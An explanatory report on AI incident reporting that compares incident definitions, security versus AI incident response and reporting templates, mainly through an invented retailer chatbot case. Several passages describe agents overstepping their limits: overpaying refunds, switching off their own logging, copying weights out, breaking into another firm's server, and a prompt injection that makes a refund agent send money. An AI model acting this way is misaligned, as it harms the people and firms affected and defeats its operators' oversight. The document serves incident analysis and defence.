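# AI incident reports: what they should contain and how they differ from security incident response

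## What an AI incident is

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include events that nearly led to harm. An AI incident report records what the system did, what conditions made that possible, who was harmed and how badly, and what the people responsible then changed. Aviation and computer security have long kept such records, but the practice is new in AI. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that companies often assign this work to people from security incident response.

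That background fits some cases badly, such as this invented one. A furniture retailer answers customers' questions with a chatbot that runs on a language model rented from an AI company. One Monday the AI company replaces the model with a newer version. The retailer's instructions to the chatbot still contain a line about a 90-day return period, left over from last winter's holiday season. That period never appeared in the old version's answers, but it does appear in the new version's. Over three weeks the chatbot gives 300 customers the 90-day figure, when the shop allows only 30 days. Forty of them wait too long and lose their refunds.

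Nobody broke in, so there is no intruder to trace. Recording only that the chatbot gave wrong information would be accurate but would not help anyone prevent a repeat. A useful record would need the exact wrong answers, the model version before and after that Monday, the leftover line, the number of customers who got the answer, the number who acted on it and what they lost. It would also need the fix and evidence that it worked. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop, Turri (2026) listed data updates, model retraining and even the response to an earlier incident among the points at which an AI system can go wrong. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, describe a real case from November 2024 in which changes to Google's search algorithms harmed independent Turkish news outlets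 by cutting their traffic by 60 to 80 per cent.

### Models, systems and agents

The word "AI" can refer to any of several parts of the retailer's chatbot. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and returns text. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before every conversation, including, in this case, the line about holiday returns. Scaffolding is the ordinary code around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tools and handles its outputs. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer or action that an investigator may be able to read later. The system is all of this together. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, also include the human operators and the workflow around the software.

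The distinction matters when investigators look for a cause. The leftover line in the system prompt did no damage for months under the old model version, and the new version might have done none without that line. The harm came from the combination, so an investigator who examined only the model or only the system prompt could reasonably have found nothing wrong.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. If the retailer let its chatbot pay out refunds directly, the same mistake would move money as well as mislead people. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to use the label only where the evidence shows consequential action in several steps, whatever the product's marketing. (When an agent takes significant actions beyond the limits set on it, and neither its operator nor an attacker told it to, the term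 is "control incident".)

The developer is the organisation that trains the model, here the AI company. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or process, here the retailer. One firm can be both. The affected person bears the consequences, often without having used the system. Definitions of "deployer" vary, which can confuse anyone comparing records. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, under which a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer. The AI Incident Database applies the word to anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, so in one case it lists as deployers both Meta and the hackers who exploited the company's AI system.

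### What counts, under three definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its definition in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

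- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where property includes money and an organisation's reputation.

"Use" covers misuse, so the definition also includes crimes in which the model worked as its developer intended. One example would be the $25.6 million scam that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites among recent harms. The OECD has a separate term, AI hazard, for anything that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

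The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in November 2020, collects reports of any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors do not rule on whether a claim is true. The system need not be the sole cause, but editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Risks that have not yet produced an event are filed separately as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category after a backlog of reports had built up. The backlog included at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which editors could not file as incidents because none documented a misidentification.

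A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), counts an event as an incident only if it becomes public. It defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

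Two more invented cases help show where these definitions differ. In the first, the retailer has turned its chatbot into an agent that pays refunds. The agent sends a batch of payments to the wrong accounts, and the retailer's bank notices and stops them. In the second, many employers use the same model to rank job applicants, and for years it ranks older applicants slightly lower, which no single applicant could detect.

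| Case | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives false refund advice; forty customers lose money | Incident | Incident, once a public source documents it | Incident only if it becomes public |
| Bank stops an agent's wrong payments | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Possibly an incident, if it becomes public |
| Hiring model disadvantages older applicants for years | Incident, if it breaches their rights | Incident if someone can trace actual decisions; otherwise an issue | Poor fit, since nothing sudden happens |

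If the 300 customers had ignored the chatbot's advice, the case would usually be an issue or a plain product error under Atherton and McGregor's guide, because the wrong answer would have harmed nobody. AIAAIC's definition also requires publicity, so there would have been no incident if the retailer had quietly repaid the forty customers. The other two collections rely on public sources, which limits the incidents they can find but doesn't affect what counts as an incident.

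The stopped payments are a near miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, along with standing conditions that could cause trouble, including elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The leftover line in the system prompt was therefore already a hazard before any customer asked about returns. The OECD term "hazard" covers both dangerous conditions and near misses, while the AIID separates the two and groups near misses with incidents.

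An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's guide, a robot that a bystander unplugs in time is a near miss, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not, because the safeguard worked. This distinction is hard to apply to agents. Suppose a clerk who approves refunds at the retailer had caught the payments instead of the bank. The guide counts operators and workflows as part of the system, which suggests that this would be a working safeguard rather than a near miss. Yet an investigator would still want to know that the agent's safety depends on a tired clerk.

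Nuclear regulation in the United States relies less on such judgements. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), reportable events there include anything that could have caused a fault in the backup system for removing residual heat, even if no fault occurred and the system wasn't needed at the time. Any event that triggers emergency core cooling is also reportable. An operator can check this list against the state of the plant without estimating how close anyone came to harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

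The hiring model is difficult for a different reason: its harm shows only in the aggregate. The OECD's phrase "circumstance or series of events" can cover such harm. The AIID seems to have become stricter about it. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database chose to index harms to society as a whole, but under the 2026 guide, editors are to treat a statistical disparity alone as an issue until they can identify the underlying decisions. Under AIAAIC's wording, the sudden event would probably have to be the newspaper story or the lawsuit, years after the first applicant was harmed.

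*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents for the AIID, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIID has less than a sixth as many incidents, even though its definition is broader and includes near misses. Much of the gap must therefore come from how each collection gathers its cases and what it treats as a single case.

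### One incident or many

One leftover instruction and one new model version produced 300 wrong answers and forty losses. These could count as one incident, forty, or 300. If the new version handles outdated instructions the same way at a thousand other shops, a million people may encounter the fault, and it is unclear whether the developer would have one incident to report or a thousand.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam used the checkpoint example to ask whether every misidentification by the facial recognition system, if it came to light, should be a separate incident. They said no, largely because editors would have too many incidents to handle. They proposed the "variant", an event with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known incident. Each variant gets a sub-number under the original incident. The 2026 guide keeps variants but lets editors open a new incident where merging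 would hide differences in actors, places or institutional responses.

Incidents can be grouped as variants only if somebody knows their cause. Two shops' chatbots may give the same bad advice for unrelated reasons, and an outsider cannot tell whether the causes match. Paeth and colleagues give the example of car crashes involving the same automated driving system, where public reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell one failure from another. When the system behind either event is unknown, the guide advises a looser "related incident" link.

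The OECD's monitor instead counts clusters of news articles. Its software adds articles to an event for four days, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event. The monitor could therefore count a scandal more than once if it comes out over several months. Allmendinger and colleagues treated each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, along with any later lawsuits and investigations. After screening the monitor's entries for actual harm and merging duplicates across all three collections, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the monitor alone had listed in the spring.

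A count of incidents alone is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against reading their totals as safety rates without a figure for how much people used the system. Whoever writes up the retailer's case can avoid the problem by reporting the numbers separately: one model version, one deployment, 300 wrong answers, and forty people who lost money. Sidhu and colleagues list the general question of whether to count such a case as one incident or many among the field's open problems.

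They also list the question of when an incident begins and ends. In the retailer's case, the end could be the last wrong answer, the deletion of the line or the last repayment. These dates may be far apart. A customer who got the bad advice on the final day can still lose a refund a month after the fix, unless somebody writes to tell them. Paeth and colleagues give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a difficult real case. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process, and some of the families lost their children to foster care, a harm with no obvious final day. Records often lack even a start date. Allmendinger and colleagues looked closely at 1,901 incidents, and for 865 of them the records didn't show when the harm began, so they used the date under which a database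 had listed the case.

### Who keeps the record, and what for

Three kinds of record are in use, each for different readers. A developer or deployer writes an internal report to find out what went wrong and fix it. The report can draw on the stored conversations, the system prompt, the exact model version and the chain of thought, which nobody else has. It may still be incomplete. In the invented case, the AI company knows what changed on that Monday and the retailer knows who lost money, so they need to share information to get a full account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders cannot analyse the incident or hold anyone to account while such reports stay inside the company.

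A report to an authority is meant to close part of that gap. A regulator that receives detailed reports from many developers can look for common causes and hold all the developers to the same standard of analysis. The public usually does not see the result. Under the EU AI Act, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but have no duty to make them public.

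Public databases of AI incidents help people elsewhere learn from individual cases and see patterns across many. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) want such reports to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and prevent similar events in other countries. The entries are short, with descriptions of about 500 characters in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and they rely on information that is already public. Companies rarely disclose incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them there.

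The retailer probably wouldn't have to report forty lost refunds to an authority, because the legal thresholds for reporting start at serious harm. No database will have an entry either, unless one of the customers goes to a newspaper. If the retailer writes an internal report, that report would then be the only record.

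## How AI incidents differ from security incidents

Suppose the retailer has its security team write that report, as companies often do. The team's existing form for attacks has a field for how the intruder got in, which nobody can fill in, and no space for the leftover line in the system prompt. Most guidance on AI incidents still starts from security practice, and much of that practice carries over.

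### How a security team handles an attack

The standard American guide to security incident response is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes", without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. Roughly, this means that someone reads or alters data they have no right to, or stops others from using it. Breaking the law, security policy or acceptable-use rules, or imminently threatening to, also counts.

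Suppose an attacker lures one of the retailer's clerks to a fake login page, captures the password and starts copying customer files at night. Monitoring software, which gathers records of logins, network traffic and file access in one place, detects a 3 a.m. login from an unfamiliar address followed by a large download, and raises an alert. The retailer does not yet know whether this is an incident, since the clerk might be travelling. An analyst compares the alert with criteria the retailer set in advance and declares an incident if it meets them.

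The next step is triage, which means deciding how serious the incident is and how fast to act. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the affected system, the data at stake, how far the attacker seems to have got and how hard recovery would be. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

Containment stops the incident from spreading. Here the team would lock the clerk's account and cut the laptop off from the network. Eradication removes whatever the attacker planted or used, such as malware, hijacked accounts and the weakness they exploited. During recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, install patches, change passwords and check everything before putting it back into service. The team then writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. In the 2012 edition of the guide, the lessons came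 at the end of the cycle, and most teams finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them.

Most of the fields in a security alert and the finished report make sense only if there is an attacker. The alert lists only the affected asset, the time and some indicators of compromise, which are technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or over. The finished report adds the attacker's route from the fake page to the file server, the vulnerability, the data exposed and the actions taken.

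Nelson and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit on purpose or that an event could trigger by accident. It can exist in a system for years without consequence, and an incident begins only when someone exploits it or something triggers it. The same distinction applies to flaws in AI models. If a researcher finds that the retailer's chatbot will reveal other customers' addresses when asked in a certain way, that is a flaw, and a useful report of it would explain how to reproduce the behaviour and which model versions show it. If a stranger then uses the trick to get a customer's address, the retailer has an incident, and its report must also record when this happened, who was affected, and what followed. One flaw can lead to many incidents, and fixing it does not help the people they have already harmed.

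### The AI system as source or as target

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance on agents that exceed their limits. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. Those limits can be implicit, and an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

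The agencies compare this with the SP 800-61 definition in a footnote. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or some information is the target, so a single event can be both. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, had proposed a similar split at a NIST workshop in May, between attacks on AI ("AI as the object") and harm through misuse or malfunction ("AI as the subject"). Their second category is wider than control incidents because it includes criminals who use a working model as a tool.

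"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies give prompt injections and deliberate backdoors as examples of causes that make an action instructed. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the model will read it, perhaps in an email or on a web page, and the model treats it as an instruction. A deliberate backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that a particular trigger activates. Somebody arranged the action in both cases, so the agencies do not treat either as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes practical sense, since the urgent task is to find the attacker and close their route in. The word "primary" still allows for uninstructed actions during an attack. If planted text told an agent to forward one message, and the agent also switched off its own logging, nobody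 would have instructed the second action.

The definition is less clear about ordinary users. If a customer politely asks the retailer's agent for a refund above its limit and the agent pays, the payment looks uninstructed, because the customer is neither the operator nor, in any normal sense, an adversary. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as actions outside the user's intent, so the same payment would not qualify under its wording. An investigator should therefore record who asked for what, as well as choosing a label.

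### Five cases

**Stolen weights.** If thieves break into an AI company's servers and copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, a security record is enough because the model played no part in the theft. An agent could also copy the weights out of the company, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to restrict any channel through which it could do so. If an agent did this uninstructed, the company would also need a record of the agent's behaviour.

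In a prompt injection attack, a fraudster emails the retailer a message with hidden text telling the refund agent to send $2,000 to the fraudster's account, and the agent sends it. This first needs a security record covering the sender, the route and the loss. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which provides common terms for describing the attack. But the security record would not normally explain why this model version followed instructions in a customer's email, or how often it still does. The retailer and the AI company need an AI incident record for that, linked to the security record.

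**A harmful answer with no attacker.** The chatbot's answer giving a 90-day return period is an example. No outsider gained access, and the system ran normally. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, places such incidents at the "application and semantic layer, not the infrastructure layer". The chatbot's answer was not a control incident either, because the chatbot only answered questions and took no action beyond its limits. The retailer therefore needs only an AI incident record. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, runs an exercise on a higher-stakes case. In it, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting fake videos after people have used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

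The refund agent may pay up to $100 without approval. It pays an angry customer $2,000 to settle a complaint, without being prompted by hidden instructions. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident outside the cyber domain, so the retailer needs a record of what the agent did and which limit it breached. It also needs a security record if the agent used a password or account it should not have had. If the agent had instead sent a permitted $80 refund to the wrong person, the event would be an ordinary malfunction. The retailer also has to decide what counts as "significant", because the agencies leave each organisation to set its own criteria and list severity scores as an area for future work.

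The bank would see the same $2,000 transfer whether a fraudster had injected the instruction or the agent had acted unprompted. The team can tell the two apart only from a log of what the agent read beforehand. It may therefore have to collect evidence for both a security incident report and an AI incident report before it knows which one it needs.

If an agent running a test for an AI company finds a weakness in another firm's server and breaks in, the AI company has a control incident and the other firm has a security incident in which the attacker is software. The victim can see which files the intruder opened, but only the AI company can see what task the agent had and what it wrote before acting. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask organisations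 to open a channel for reports from affected third parties and, in their eighth practice, to coordinate with affected parties, but both measures are voluntary.

An AI incident can involve an outside system without a break-in. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) recounts that a model being tested by the AI developer Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website, and that the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Someone filling in a form with fields only for compromised systems would have had almost nothing to record.

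### The two records compared

The table compares a typical record of an attack with a typical record of an AI incident that had no attacker. Records of events such as the prompt injection need entries from both columns.

| | Security record | AI incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert from monitoring software, or a warning from outside | User complaints, a shift in outputs, or an alert about an agent's actions |
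| Evidence | Network traffic, logins, file changes, malware | Prompts, outputs, system prompt, model version, tool calls, agent memory |
| Cause | An attacker, their route and the vulnerability they used | Contributing factors in training, instructions, tools and context, sometimes with no single defect |
| Containment | Isolate machines, lock accounts, block addresses | Switch off a feature or tool, filter outputs, go back to an earlier model, stop the agent |
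| Repair | Remove malware, patch the weakness, restore clean backups | Change the instructions, permissions, filters or the model itself |
| Proof of repair | The old attack fails and no trace of the intruder remains | The behaviour stays rare or absent across many varied trials and a period of monitoring |
| People notified | Managers, affected customers and partners, regulators, sometimes police | People who relied on the output or suffered from it, the developer or deployer, owners of outside systems, authorities where the law requires it |

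The people affected by an AI incident can be harder to identify and reach than those affected by a security incident. When an attacker copies a customer file, the file usually shows whom to notify. The retailer must search its stored conversations to find the 300 people who got the wrong return period, and customers who chatted without logging in may be impossible to reach. Applicants whom a biased hiring model ranked lower may not know that an AI system was involved.

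### Noticing the incident

The retailer's network traffic looked normal during the three bad weeks, because customers connected and the chatbot sent replies of normal length. According to undated Microsoft guidance on AI incident response, security teams usually watch network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs, but AI incidents tend to produce different signals. These include unusual patterns in outputs, a spike in user reports, unexpected behaviour after an update, and shifts in the scores of classifiers, which are programs that rate content as safe or unsafe. A company that does not collect these signals may first hear of the problem from customers or social media.

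None of them would have caught the 90-day answer with certainty. A classifier built to detect abuse or dangerous instructions isn't designed to flag a polite sentence about returns. The retailer could have compared the chatbot's answers with its actual policy, but only if somebody had thought to build that check. Customer complaints may be the main way such mistakes are discovered, so a record should note when the first complaint arrived and how long it took to reach someone who could act on it.

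The evidence may also be missing. Amazon Web Services (2026) told the May workshop that its customers lack an AI-specific evidence trail, including prompt logs, model version history and traces of agents' decisions. If such evidence is "not collected before the incident, it does not exist," according to its slides. Companies often have good reasons to keep few records, since prompts can contain private information. Microsoft notes that strong privacy defaults limit what investigators can later reconstruct, and it recommends resolving the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

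Containing an AI incident can destroy evidence. For an attack on a model with stored memory, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. This could erase the text that misled the model, so the framework tells teams to make forensic copies first, much as a security team copies a disk before wiping it.

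### Behaviour that does not repeat

Security investigators like to reproduce an attack by running the same input through the same code, then change the code and confirm that the failure no longer occurs. Microsoft argues that AI undermines this method, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer once may produce a different answer the next time.

The main reason is that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software around it typically picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the retailer's new model version gives the 90-day figure in one in fifty conversations about returns. An investigator who asks the question fifty times still has a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of never seeing the error. A customer's accurate complaint could then look mistaken. CoSAI tells teams to keep the raw output, along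 with the system prompt, the user's prompt and any other settings, because they cannot count on the model to produce the same output again.

Some bugs in ordinary software are also hard to reproduce, because they appear only when two operations happen to coincide. Turning off the random choice in a model would not fully solve the problem, because customers phrase the same question in many ways and a small change in wording can change the answer. In an AI incident record, "we could not reproduce it" is therefore weak evidence unless the record also gives the number of attempts, the wordings and the settings.

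### No patch for one behaviour

When a software bug lets an attacker in, engineers can often fix it by rewriting a few lines without changing the rest of the program. They usually can't fix a model's tendency to repeat outdated instructions this way. The tendency comes from a very large number of weights that also affect how the model follows useful instructions, so training the model to remove it may change other behaviour. Changes outside the model are more precise but narrower. Deleting the leftover line would fix the retailer's chatbot at once, but the model could still make the same kind of mistake at another shop.

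Microsoft adds that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and that the response should not wait for certainty. Its teams repair in stages. Within the first hour, they block known bad inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the protection. Last, they do the slower work of updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the system. After each stage, they keep monitoring under varied conditions, because a single successful test proves little. An AI incident record needs a date for each change, or readers may later mistake a temporary filter for the final repair.

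Security repairs are not always straightforward either. Nelson and colleagues note that after a highly skilled intrusion, an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system because it cannot be sure what the attacker left behind. AI security may also be moving away from the idea of a final fix. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

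### One process or two

In *Thought for the week*, Baker McKenzie lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) advises large companies against a separate playbook for AI incidents, arguing that a new process would add work and confusion, especially since these incidents often overlap with security, privacy and intellectual property. Companies already know whom to call in a crisis, who takes charge and how to bring in outside help. Microsoft likewise finds that clear ownership, early containment and a culture in which staff feel safe reporting problems carry over to AI.

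The October guidance follows the same approach. NIST, NSA and CISA say they build on SP 800-61, and their stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) would be familiar to any security team. Many of their measures are standard security advice, such as giving agents only the access they need and limiting their connections to an approved list. A less familiar measure is to give agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits. It is the only one of the ten measures under the first practice without a reference to earlier security guidance. These instructions are part of the evidence when an agent is involved in an incident, whereas investigators have no such task description for an intruder.

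CoSAI's framework goes furthest in adapting the security process. It adds tasks for AI systems to each function in SP 800-61. For example, "respond" includes switching to a safe earlier copy of the model, and "recover" includes retraining from a trusted starting point and testing for bias. The framework also puts machine learning engineers and data scientists on the response team.

The framework also shows how security assumptions can persist after such an adaptation. Its summary lists biased decisions and declining accuracy among AI incidents, but its detailed catalogue sorts events by attack vector and area of impact. The catalogue groups an agent that closes the curtains when someone says "thanks" with jailbreaks and prompt injections. For the review after an incident, CoSAI lists four kinds of cause: flaws in the system's architecture, errors in implementing security controls, operational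 failures and new attack techniques. The retailer would probably have to classify its leftover line as an operational failure. The form would then omit the new model version, even though the line had done no harm before the model changed.

This is the best argument for separate treatment, and some people responsible for the security guide seem open to it. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) reminded the May workshop that SP 800-61 is for teams that handle cybersecurity incidents, and asked which examples would justify new guidance. At the same event, Raunak and Cihon proposed two workstreams, one to update security practice for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

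Different needs for secrecy are another reason to keep the records separate. Nelson and colleagues tell teams to restrict access to incident records, which may describe weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. That is sensible for a break-in, but it would be a poor default for the refund case, where other shops using the same model could benefit from the details and a criminal could do little with them. Supporters of a single process can reply that security teams already share attack information with their peers and could also publish edited AI records. Somebody would still have to set a different default for cases like the refund one.

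Microsoft recommends expanding the list of incident categories, because a team without a category for a harm will file it under "other" and lose useful information. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends extending the existing categories, and agreeing in advance whether the security, application or AI team is in charge. These are reasonable fixes for triage, but they help less with analysis, where the investigator needs to know how the model was trained and instructed and may have to get that information from a developer at another company.

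NIST appears to be pursuing both options. The report from its May workshop, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin announcing the report, future work includes updating SP 800-61, exploring new resources for model developers, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

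A shared process for AI and security incidents makes the most sense in the first hours, when people may not yet know whether an attacker is involved but somebody has to stop the harm. It makes much less sense for the written record. The retailer could sensibly have one number for staff to call and one person with the authority to switch the chatbot off, but use a separate form to record what the model did and why.

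## What existing report templates ask for

The retailer could base that form on an existing template. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the OECD, an American research centre, the European Commission and a group of researchers all published templates for AI incident reports. The templates cover harm in similar ways but differ more on what the system did, why it did it and what anyone changed afterwards.

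### A form for anyone

The OECD wanted a form that many countries could share and anyone could fill in. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four resources and added 19 more to fill gaps. The submitter can be an official, a campaigner, a user, a person the incident harmed, an employee of the company behind the system, or someone who has only studied the case.

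Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. An outsider could supply all seven from a newspaper article. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisations that developed or deployed it are optional, so a report can meet every mandatory criterion without naming the product.

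Submitters tick one or more of six categories to describe how the system is linked to the incident. The system may have caused the incident directly, contributed to it, or failed to act, as when fraud detection software misses a suspicious payment. The other three categories are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Human error includes incorrect configuration by an operator, so the retailer's leftover line would probably go there. Submitters can also tick optional boxes to link the incident to the training data, the model or the interaction of several systems, with a short explanation.

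The form has an optional field for corrective action, with the choices prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. This field is mainly useful to submitters from the company that developed or deployed the system, since few others would know what was done. Another optional field asks for steps to reproduce the incident, but there is none for the system prompt or activity logs. Perset and colleagues accept that policymakers may want more information on causes and mitigations from people with privileged access.

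### Forms for companies

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is written for governments that want to make reporting compulsory. It lists nine components of an incident report: type of event, type of harm, mechanism of harm, severity, technical information, context, the people and organisations involved, incident response and ethical impact. Companies under a mandatory scheme would complete all nine. Voluntary reporters could skip some, and members of the public would get a shorter form.

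Dixon and Frase noticed that reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity document near misses and existing safeguards more rigorously than AI collections do, and they included both. Under safeguards, the retailer could write that it had a clear returns policy but no check that the chatbot's answers matched it. A reader would learn more from this than from a tick beside "human error".

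Companies would attach standard documents for technical information: a system card, a model card and a datasheet on the training data. A model card describes a model's intended use, training data and test results. It is the same for every shop that rents the model, so it would not contain the leftover line. The retailer's own system card might contain it if someone had kept the card up to date.

CSET's list has no separate component for what the system did. Dixon and Frase mention an incident description only when they discuss the shorter form for the public. A company could describe the model's training and the customers' losses at length but leave out the sentence that misled those customers. A regulator could easily add the missing field, since Dixon and Frase expect regulators to adapt the list. The list does include incident response as a full component, partly so that outsiders can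 judge how well organisations respond.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is a draft form for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants. The company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, called the provider, usually fills in the form, but deployers and authorised representatives can also do so. The form does not mark individual fields as mandatory, and some fields apply only to an initial or a final report.

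Much of this form is suited to reporting a faulty machine, with spaces for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version. A field labelled "Model" comes just before the catalogue number, so it probably means the product model, not the AI model inside. One text box covers what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. The only numerical measure of harm is an estimate of the users affected. For the hiring model that ranked older applicants lower, the users are the employers, so the estimate would not include the applicants who were harmed.

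The form has two fields for corrective action, one for remedial steps after the incident and one for the provider's initial corrective or preventive measures. The part for final reports covers root causes and whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment. That part has no field for the permanent fix, so the provider would have to describe it in an earlier field or under general comments.

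In November 2025 the Commission published another template, for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models that developers sell for many uses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields match Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for such models, which developers can sign voluntarily. The developer fills it in. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items, all of which the developer must supply to the best of its knowledge. The initial report contains seven:

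- the start and end dates, or the best approximations;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

A root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as earlier near misses, can come after the initial report. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed, so the initial report need not quote the model. That order would be strange for the retailer, because the wrong sentence about returns is the first thing it learns. It makes more sense for a developer that reads about a death in the news and then needs weeks to get the conversation from another company.

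### A form for uncertain answers

Sidhu and colleagues compared these approaches before writing a template of their own in July 2026. Developers, deployers, users and third parties can all fill it in and send it to an outside body. It follows five principles:

- **Iterative:** each report is an initial, follow-up or final one, and an ID links it to the others on the same incident.
- **Pragmatic:** the initial report covers only what a reporter can reasonably know.
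- **Epistemically transparent:** reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown.
- **Unambiguous:** precise questions suggest what to consider, instead of simply requesting the "likely causality".
- **Analysable:** software can read the reports, so that researchers can sort them into finer categories later.

The mandatory fields cover the reporter's name, affiliation and role; the dates when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal; the model's name, version and intended use; the people or things affected; the harm; and suspected contributing factors.

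This template is the only one of the five with a separate field for observable behaviour, and its instructions tell reporters to leave out causal explanations. For example, a reporter would write "The chatbot told a customer that the return period was 90 days" rather than "The chatbot followed an outdated instruction". This separation is useful because early explanations often turn out to be wrong, while an accurate description remains useful. Oddly, the field is not marked as mandatory.

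Reporters can mark dates, the number of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. If the retailer leaves the number of affected customers blank, a reader can't tell whether nobody was affected, nobody counted or somebody forgot the question. Marking the number "unknown" shows that the retailer still has to count, and marking it "estimated" shows that 300 shouldn't be read as an exact figure. The Commission's template for general-purpose models takes a looser approach. Developers must record that information is missing, according to act legal.

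The template does not apply the idea everywhere. The model version is mandatory but has no such marking. A customer would rarely know the version, and the retailer might know only the product's name, so some reporters will guess.

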